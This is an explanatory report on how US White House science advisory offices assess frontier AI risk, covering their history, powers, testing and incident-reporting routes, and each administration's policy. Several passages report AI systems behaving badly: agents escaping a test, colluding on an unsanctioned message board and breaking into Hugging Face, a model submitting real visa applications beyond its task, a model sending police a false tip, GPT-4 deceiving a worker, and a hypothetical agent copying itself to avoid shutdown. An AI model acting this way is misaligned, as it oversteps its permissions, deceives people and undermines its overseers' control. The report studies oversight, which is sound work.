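# How presidential science advisory offices assess frontier AI risk

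## The offices, their powers and the AI risks at issue

A small group of offices in and around the White House advises the president of the United States on science. The best known are the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a part-time council whose members come mostly from outside government. These offices and their predecessors have advised on missiles, airliners, energy and research budgets. They now also advise on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and on the danger that such models could help people do serious harm or escape their operators' control. Other governments have similar bodies. The American offices advise on AI but do not make the decisions about how to govern it.

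### Who does what

"Science adviser" is an informal title, and two posts lie behind it. One is the director of OSTP, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The other is the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, whom the president appoints alone. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, an overview for Congress, notes that the assistant's title can bring extra status and access, and that a president may give both posts to one person, split them or leave the assistant's post empty. The directors under George W. Bush and in Donald Trump's first term did not have the second title. Michael Kratsios, the director in 2026, holds both, as Donovan (2026) notes in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*

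The difference matters for secrecy because Congress can require the director to testify, but the assistant may decline, as Sargent and Shea (2014) explain in *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*. The extent of that protection is disputed. According to Blevins, several congressional committees and the only court to address the question directly have rejected the idea that close presidential advisers are immune.

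OSTP's legal basis is the 1976 Act, codified in the U.S. Code at *§ 6612. Director; Associate Directors* and the surrounding sections. The director's "primary function" is to advise on the scientific and technical aspects of issues that need attention at the highest levels of government. The director must also evaluate the federal research effort, help with research budgets and help the president coordinate research programmes. Each year, OSTP staff propose budget priorities and comment on agencies' requests, but the president, the budget director and the Cabinet make the final choices. Congress has added other tasks. For example, after each new national security strategy, the director must submit a science and technology strategy like the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026).

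OSTP must divide its attention between AI risk and all of this other work. The ten most recent items on its White House web page, dated May to October 2026, include technology agreements with Sweden and Finland, science medals and more than $5 billion for AI in scientific research. None has AI risk in its title.

The office is also small. Congress gave it just under $8 million for 2023, Blevins reports, and the president's budget asked for 46 full-time posts, compared with an estimated 516 at the budget office. A staff list from October 2022 nevertheless had 136 names, because OSTP borrows people from agencies, universities and fellowship programmes. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, sees a possible conflict of interest because outside donors pay for some of the fellows. It pointed to reported contributions from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

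The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which President Clinton created by executive order in 1993, is responsible for coordination between agencies. The president chairs it and Cabinet secretaries are members, but according to Blevins they rarely attend, and OSTP staff do the work with mid-level agency officials. The NSTC has no budget of its own.

Apart from its two co-chairs, PCAST's members come from outside the federal government. The council too rests on an executive order, a written presidential instruction that a later president can cancel. George H. W. Bush founded it in 1990, and every president since has re-established it. Executive Order 14177 of 23 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), created the present version. It allows up to 24 members, while President Biden's council could have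 up to 32. The co-chairs are two White House officials, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology and the Special Advisor for AI & Crypto. The president picks the other members, who serve unpaid. Agencies must give the council scientific information when the co-chairs ask for it, as far as the law permits, and the co-chairs can request security clearances for members who need to see classified material. Under the order, the council was to end after two years unless the president extended it. A further order continued it in September 2025, according to a note in the Federal Register (2025).

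### From Sputnik to PCAST

President Eisenhower created the post of science adviser in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The adviser chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), PCAST's forerunner. Its eighteen scientists and engineers met in Washington for two days each month and supervised panels with several hundred more. In 1962 the adviser's staff became the Office of Science and Technology. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes the purpose of this advisory system as independent advice, which could offset the sometimes self-serving recommendations of the agencies. For example, the president could ask PSAC whether a weapon would work instead of relying on the agency that wanted to build it.

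The system worked best at the start. In his memoir of advising Presidents Nixon and Ford, *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002) counts the creation of NASA and improvements in missiles and spy satellites among the early successes. He attributes much of this to the adviser and PSAC being almost the only people in Eisenhower's White House who worked on national security. Under Kennedy, the staff of the National Security Council grew and took over that work. The science office moved into matters such as car emissions, where technical analysis settled fewer questions and the politics were harder.

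Then PSAC's members began to disagree with the president in public. Former members and consultants testified against Nixon's plan for an antimissile system, and others had opposed his supersonic airliner. In the autumn of 1972, the committee met to discuss improving its relations with the president and learned that the meeting was its last. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told Stever at the door. Formally, Nixon accepted the members' pro forma resignations and did not replace them, according to Sargent and Shea.

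In January 1973 Nixon sent Congress his *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973*, which also abolished the Office of Science and Technology and transferred its functions to the National Science Foundation, the agency that funds basic research. In his message he gave administrative reasons: the agencies had become more capable, the president's staff should be smaller, and closing the science office together with a space council would save more than $2 million a year. He would go mainly to the Department of Defense for advice on military technology. Stever thinks the antimissile quarrel was the immediate cause but not a full explanation, because distrust had been building for a long time. Stever was not neutral, but Nixon was also unlikely to tell Congress if annoyance with his advisers was a reason. Congress had sixty days to react and did nothing, and one congressman told Stever he guessed the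 president could organize his White House any way he wanted.

The White House had no science office for the next three years, while biologists were first arguing over the safety of recombinant DNA. Stever advised from the National Science Foundation. President Ford wanted to restore the office, this time by statute, but he and the Senate disagreed about how much power to give it. One bill from Senator Edward Kennedy would have let the new director set funding levels for federal science and required the president to explain any refusal of the director's recommendations. Officials objected, above all to the budget power, and Kennedy modified his position. Ford signed the Act on 11 May 1976. Its declaration of policy, reproduced in the U.S. Code (1999), calls for the president to have "independent, expert judgment" available. Under the Act, the director advises on budgets but cannot set them,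 and the president need not explain rejecting the advice.

### What the offices cannot do

OSTP, PCAST and the NSTC cannot regulate companies, so they cannot license or fine an AI developer or keep a model off the market. OSTP has some influence over how federal agencies run research. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required it to issue uniform policies for research agencies on subjects such as research security. This influence extends to private companies only through federal funding or a federal agency.

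The offices cannot compel tests either. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. They must also design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The science adviser is one of several officials whom the others must consult. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

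The executive branch as a whole can act more forcefully than OSTP. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The OSTP director's statutory functions would not support such an order.

The offices also cannot publish what the president wants to keep private. In a letter of 3 April 1970, Lee DuBridge, then science adviser, wrote that Nixon himself had requested a study of the supersonic airliner and that the White House would not release it. DuBridge added that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the study was "highly critical" of the aircraft. Primack and von Hippel read this as an attempt to deceive Congressman Henry Reuss about the study's conclusions. PCAST works more openly because it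 is a formal federal advisory committee, but the president chooses its members and can dissolve it.

### Frontier AI and three kinds of risk

A frontier model one year may be ordinary the next, so any fixed list of frontier models quickly goes out of date. The term "general-purpose" matters as much as "most capable" because the same model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer, and its developer cannot easily sell one of these abilities without the others.

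Order 14409 uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model". Officials set the threshold, but the order requires them to base it on cyber capability alone. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

Three kinds of risk recur in government discussion of these models. One is cyberattack, in which someone uses a model to break into computer systems or damage them. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, reported that an Anthropic model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, by the company's count, and could also work out how to exploit them, which shortens the time hackers need to prepare an attack. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first, and the June order sets up a clearinghouse for that purpose.

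Biological misuse means using a model to make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin. For example, someone with bad intentions and a little laboratory training might repeatedly fail to grow a virus and find no explanation in textbooks. A sufficiently capable model might help them find the problem, as an experienced colleague would. The worry is that such help could enable far more people to do this work.

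Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. For example, an AI agent in charge of a company's computers could discover that engineers plan to shut it down, copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep running. White House papers from 2026 use the term "model control" for this family of concerns. According to the Congressional Research Service, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security similarly calls for the AI systems that security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable".

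In cyberattacks and biological misuse, a person intends the harm and the model makes it easier, so stopping the person, adding safeguards to the model or protecting the target can all help. There may be no ill-intentioned person to stop in a loss of control. An adviser then has to judge how a system will behave in conditions nobody has yet observed, which is harder than testing whether it can find a software flaw.

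### Four questions about influence

An advisory office can produce an excellent report that changes nothing, so its publications are a poor guide to its importance. It helps to ask whether the office had the evidence, whether it recommended something definite, whether a body with power acted on the recommendation, and whether the result lasted.

Without evidence, an adviser can only repeat what an agency or a company has already told the White House, and can't provide the independent check that PSAC once did. This is a practical problem with AI because the order that established the present PCAST requires federal agencies, but not companies, to share scientific information with the council. The company that built a new model holds much of the information about it.

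A definite recommendation names who should do what, preferably by when, so that an outsider can later check whether they did it. If a council instead urges the government to "strengthen coordination", almost anything that happens afterwards will count as following the advice.

The offices lack the power to act on their own advice, so their influence depends on whether the advice leads an agency, Congress or the president to act. Timing alone is weak evidence that it did, because an agency may have planned a measure before the advice arrived, and an administration may commission a report that supports what it already wants to do. Evidence that the advice changed someone's plans is much stronger than a decision that merely matches the advice.

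A new president can reverse a predecessor's decisions. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025.

A science adviser's recommendation can be clear and well supported and still have no effect, because the adviser has no power to order anyone to follow it. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a new model can coach people with no training in biology through most of the work of producing a toxin. OSTP staff check the results with outside specialists. The science adviser then writes to the president that, from 1 March, the Commerce Department should require every model above a stated size to pass an independent biological test before release. Commerce's lawyers reply that no statute lets the department require this. The president's economic advisers also dislike the idea, and nobody in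 Congress takes up a bill, so no requirement takes effect on 1 March.

These questions favour advice that leaves a written record. Stever credits the old science office with "killing some truly bad ideas" in military technology, but an adviser who does that in a meeting may leave nothing for an outsider to find. A poor score can therefore mean that an office had little influence or that nobody recorded the influence it had.

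## How safety evidence reaches the White House

OSTP has no laboratory for testing frontier models. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run the first tests on their own computers, and a few government agencies can run more if the developer gives them access. The science adviser therefore learns of a dangerous result only when a company or an agency shares it. Since 2023, results have had five main routes to the White House: a legal reporting duty that ended in January 2025, voluntary testing at the Commerce Department, the testing process of Executive Order 14409, private briefings by companies and, since October 2026, incident reports. Of the routes still open, only the Order 14409 process gives the science adviser a published role, and the agencies in charge need only consult the adviser.

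### The reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the federal government how they trained and protected those models. Developers also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do something dangerous. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

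Executive Order 14110 required developers of frontier models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department, and OSTP depended on Commerce to share them. A developer that had never tested for a particular danger had no result to report. When President Trump rescinded the order, the requirement lost its legal basis, and developers then chose what to show the government.

### Voluntary testing at the Commerce Department

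Commerce already had another way to get results, through its testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The centre was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the centre test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Their agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up on 5 May 2026, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that quoted the official announcement.

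These agreements let government testers examine a model directly, which Biden's reporting duty did not, but they are weaker in other ways. A developer can decline to sign, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the early agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* notes that the centre still has no permanent legal standing. An administration could therefore close it without asking Congress.

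The Commerce centre matters most for biological risk. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide, describes the centre's mandate as leading evaluations of abilities relevant to national security, including cyber and biology. The process under Order 14409 measures only cyber ability. If a new model could help someone culture a virus, the centre would be the part of government most likely to find out, and it would have to tell the White House on its own initiative. The centre may not keep this work. In mid-2025, when its future was uncertain, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could evaluate how much AI helps with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

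The way the centre itself reports to the White House changed in autumn 2026. CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to "an office of the White House", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The account comes from two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

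The description fits OSTP, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the chief of staff's office equally well, and no source identifies which one it was. If it was OSTP, the science adviser now receives test results directly. Otherwise, the results may now bypass the adviser altogether.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House would politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials would alter or mute findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do such work. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, because a shorter path gets an alarming result to senior officials sooner, which also gives them an earlier chance to suppress it. Suppressing it would be easier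 because the centre had stopped publishing its research, so few outsiders would know that the result existed.

### The testing process of Executive Order 14409

The June 2026 order set up a separate process with the NSA at its centre. The text in the Federal Register lays it out roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build a classified benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tests, of how well a model can hack. They consult the science adviser, the National Cyber Director and NIST.
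2. A developer with a model under development may ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and defence officials.
4. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

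The order is ambiguous about the adviser's part in the third step. It refers to determining the threshold at which a model counts as covered, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. On a narrow reading, the NSA must consult the adviser about the threshold but not when it scores a particular model. On a broader reading, which Horizon appears to share, the director makes a determination for each model, and the adviser should hear about each one. Either way, the NSA need not follow the adviser's view. The order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but has no similar provision for giving OSTP the underlying results.

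Classification is another obstacle. OSTP staff without the right clearance could not read classified results, and the adviser could not simply send them to a university specialist for a second opinion.

The government finished the voluntary framework, which sets the terms for developers' participation, by its August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration planned to share details only with companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to this arrangement.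 The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered.

Most of what is public comes from leaks. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed on the framework said that it covers closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, but not open models, which anyone can download. The government would hold the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so a worrying result would reach the government when the developer had little time to change the model.

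The same sources said that various administration officials, rather than a single office, would conduct the review. Those officials may or may not include OSTP staff. Without the published text, outsiders cannot tell who must send results to whom.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch errors. She proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers for money. Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money but thinks both are manageable.

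One argument for the NSA is that it has some of the government's deepest technical talent in cybersecurity, as Horizon notes. Another is secrecy, since the benchmark would be less useful if hackers or AI developers could study it in advance. But secrecy doesn't require the NSA to check its own work, because a cleared outside laboratory could check the benchmark without publishing it. OpenAI and others would go further and put evaluation under a civilian agency. A second assessor would help the science adviser only if OSTP also received its findings.

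How much a developer can hold back is disputed. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI said it had previewed its GPT-5.6 model to the government and would start with a limited release at the government's request. In the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner considers these steps together to be de facto licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

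If they are right, a developer has a strong reason to show the government its results, even if the order calls this voluntary. That would close the first gap. It would do little to close the next one, because the developer would want to satisfy the officials who can block a release, and the science adviser is not one of them.

In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes Trump's order as real progress and a government benchmark as a better basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. That seems right for cyber risks, because the government would measure them itself instead of trusting a company's red-team report. But reporting was mandatory under Biden's order, and its threshold for biological models could catch some that a cyber benchmark would miss.

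### Briefings by the companies

A company can also skip the agencies and talk to senior officials. Horizon's guide outlines talks that several officials held in spring 2026 about Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities led to the June order. In April, before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about model security. On the day Anthropic announced the model, Bessent called together the chief executives of the largest banks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, joined Bessent in meetings with Anthropic on how to respond.

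Kratsios does not appear in Horizon's account of these meetings, though he may have attended some of them or heard about them afterwards. The officials it names could act on the problem themselves. Bessent's department is responsible for the security of the banking system, and Wiles had influence with the president. A company with urgent news has good reason to go to such people first.

Company briefings are fast and can cover dangers that no official test measures, but the company chooses what to present. If a Treasury secretary heard that a model can break into bank software, someone independent would need to ask how many attempts it took, how well defended the software was and whether other models could do the same. The science adviser could ask these questions if someone passed on the details. A briefing may also leave no document for an adviser to examine later.

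Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reported in July that the administration had set up a coordination group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software flaws they discover. This information helps a hospital or a power company repair its systems. OSTP would learn much less from it about the AI model that found a flaw, such as whether the model had acted outside its instructions.

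### Incident reports

In 2026, AI models began to cause problems outside their tests, and the government had no established way to learn about them. In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

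OpenAI published its own report and allowed METR's investigation, but Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that no US federal law clearly required it to report anything. They also describe two slower disclosures. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed the hacks only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

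State and European laws filled little of the gap. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But state officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the unpublished White House framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models awaiting release.

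Two Anthropic cases finally prompted the White House to act. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) recounts that one of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. In July, another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

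On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, the new White House task force on AI, said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that doing so was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the full statement and noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it. On 15 October the task force held its first formal meeting and gave Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, the job of building a reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

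The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). *Key Practices* defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to, and that undermines the controls meant to keep it within its task or under human oversight. The action counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker told the agent to do it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The visa applications fit this definition well, since nobody had hacked the model or asked it to use the real form.

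The guidance also defines near-misses, events that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These could help an adviser judge the risk of loss of control, because forty blocked escape attempts would be stronger evidence of a pattern in how the models behave than one successful escape, which may be a fluke.

Evidence of an incident can still fail to reach OSTP at several points. The company first has to notice the incident, which took about two months in Philadelphia. It then has to decide to report it, and Hoefer warns that a candid report can give evidence to someone suing the company. The task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent. Finally, the reports go to other bodies, and no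 published rule requires a copy to be sent to OSTP. The guidance has channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA, and Michael's system belongs to a task force whose four leaders come from intelligence, the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office.

At the same meeting, the task force decided to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisory council, PCAST, which gives the council a particular reason to want these reports. PCAST can request them from NIST or the NSA, but it cannot make OpenAI or Anthropic hand over the original logs.

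Those logs matter because experts disagree about what the incidents mean, and a two-page summary would not settle the question. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the incidents on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress could create a reporting regime. On that view, the Hugging Face break-in was mainly a security failure. An adviser more worried about loss of control would ask why so many agents joined in.

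Attacks carried out with AI need a different kind of report, one from the victims. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report these attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which retold a Reuters story. Reporting would again be voluntary, so the White House would hear only about the attacks that victims chose to disclose.

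### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A finding can move through government without OSTP playing any visible part, as an announcement on 5 December 2026 shows. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

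The government had begun to act before the public knew. The Record (2026), a cybersecurity news site, covered the official response in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The known roles are these:

| Body | Known part |
|---|---|
| US government, recipients unnamed | Heard from both companies before the announcement |
| NSA | Urged the most sensitive US networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards |
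| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Received a briefing from the United States and confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use |
| NIST | No known part; its statement of 3 December concerned separate, published research on lattice cryptography |
| OSTP | No known part |

None of the formal routes quite fits this case, in which the models produced new mathematics with consequences for security. The benchmark under Order 14409 measures how well a model can hack, and the October guidance covers agents that act without instructions. The companies chose to disclose the mathematics, much as Anthropic had chosen to discuss Mythos in the spring.

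The NSA could respond without OSTP. Its director is also responsible for the security of classified and military networks, so the agency could judge the mathematics and warn the operators of those networks itself. Someone may have briefed Kratsios privately, but nothing public shows what he received, whether he had anyone check it, or what he told the president.

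## How each administration has described AI risk

OSTP has contributed to major statements on AI under every president since Barack Obama, leading the work on some and playing only a small part in others. In 2016 government scientists treated superintelligent machines as a concern for later decades. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models that might evade human control. President Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office, but by October 2026 his task force was demanding that companies disclose incidents in which their AI systems misbehaved.

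### The Obama report of 2016

In October 2016 the NSTC's Committee on Technology published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report led by OSTP staff. AI at the time was good at narrow tasks. That March, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, but it could do nothing else. Other programs recognised faces or translated text, and none could write working software on request.

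Most of the risks in the report came from these narrow systems. The committee discussed biased software in criminal justice and hiring, accidents with self-driving cars, lost jobs, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. It also warned that a system may work well in the "closed world" of the laboratory and then fail in the "open world", where events are unpredictable. Its 23 recommendations were mainly about research, training and ways to adapt existing safety rules, such as those for aircraft and cars.

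The report also briefly discusses "General AI", meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The committee agreed with industry experts that nobody would build one for "at least decades". It described the fear that such a system could design better versions of itself until humans lost control, and concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It thought prudence justified some attention to harmful superintelligence, as long as that did not become the main driver of policy.

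Its reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified, namely deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and pay for research into the longer-term ones. This reasoning is sound if general AI is far away and work on today's systems carries over to stronger ones. It is less convincing about the scale of the effort, because a government that took the fear seriously would probably have spent much more on research into controlling AI, even in 2016.

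The committee did hedge, citing a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. It also recommended that government experts watch for AI milestones and report them to senior officials, and that companies tell the government which milestones they expected to reach soon. The recommendation to companies was a voluntary forerunner of the reporting duty that Biden imposed in 2023.

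### The first Trump term

On 11 February 2019 Trump signed *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the earliest AI order listed on his administration's official page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The order launched the American AI Initiative, which Michael Kratsios, then a senior technology official at OSTP, helped lead.

The main danger described in the order is that the United States might lose its lead in AI. The order directed agencies to prioritize AI research, open up government data, train workers and remove barriers to using AI. It also called for protecting civil liberties and privacy, and for keeping critical AI technology away from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Kratsios returned to the concern about adversaries' access in 2026.

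Three days after Trump signed the order, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company at first held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and could write short essays and simple code. Both models were early signs that one model might do many jobs, but neither could help much with an attack on a computer network.

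The White House budget office, in coordination with OSTP, also issued guidance on AI regulation in November 2020 as a result of the 2019 order. The guidance warned agencies against a precautionary approach that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard. Its definitions limited it to "narrow" AI and excluded general AI, including systems able to improve their own abilities. It did not explain the exclusion, whereas Obama's committee had given a reason for setting the subject aside.

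Another order, in December 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI. Agencies were to keep ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose results were inconsistent with their intended use. This would let an agency shut off a faulty program, such as one that wrongly rejects benefit claims, but it assumes the program will not resist being shut off.

Congress separately passed the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill and required OSTP to set up a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office. The office was to coordinate federal AI research, support the committees that oversee it and act as a point of contact for industry and universities. Its job was to promote AI, and Congress did not ask it to investigate dangerous models. But the act did require NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI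 risks, which NIST published in January 2023.

### Biden's turn from civil rights to catastrophic misuse

OSTP wrote its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (October 2022) for a different kind of danger. The Blueprint covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. A typical case is a landlord who uses software to screen tenants, or an employer whose hiring program marks down women. OSTP set out five principles:

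- systems should be safe and effective
- they should not discriminate
- people should have control over their data
- people should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached its result
- people should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human being

One example in OSTP's Blueprint was a model that hundreds of hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it performed worse than its designers claimed and wore out staff with false alarms. This kind of harm was already happening, and OSTP could document it. The Blueprint was not binding and did not address AI that helps make weapons or escapes its operators' control.

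Eight weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in March 2023 it released GPT-4, a much stronger model that could pass professional exams and write useful software. Before the GPT-4 release, testers working with OpenAI examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found it ineffective at this. In one exercise, though, it claimed to have poor eyesight and got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

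The White House changed its language within months. It obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July and from eight more in September (White House, 2023). Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists internal and external testing before release, protection against hackers and disloyal staff, watermarks on AI-generated content, and sharing information about risks. One of the eight was Scale AI, where Kratsios was an executive between his two periods in government.

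The commitments also listed what testers should look for, starting with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, followed by cyberattacks. Further down were a model's abilities to control physical systems and to "self-replicate", or make copies of itself. Bias and discrimination, which had been central to the Blueprint nine months before, came last. Loss of control, a scenario that the government had described and put aside in 2016, had thus become something for companies to test for.

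Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 turned these concerns into a legal definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that posed a serious risk to security, public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such risks: a model could make it substantially easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Models with technical safeguards still met the definition, because someone might remove the safeguards.

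The same order continued the rights agenda, with sections on workers, consumers, privacy and discrimination. It also gave agencies well over a hundred tasks, including one for OSTP to develop a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. For companies, however, the firm new duties applied to developers of the largest models and owners of large computing clusters. The order added little federal oversight of the software landlords use to screen tenants beyond the laws that already applied.

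A year later Biden extended the approach to national security in a memorandum that Order 14110 had called for. *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for the ability to carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models. No model had done either of these last two things outside a test, so the government's preparations for loss of control were based on a forecast.

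### The repeal and the AI Action Plan

Three days after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made global dominance in AI the goal of US policy. It gave the science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan.

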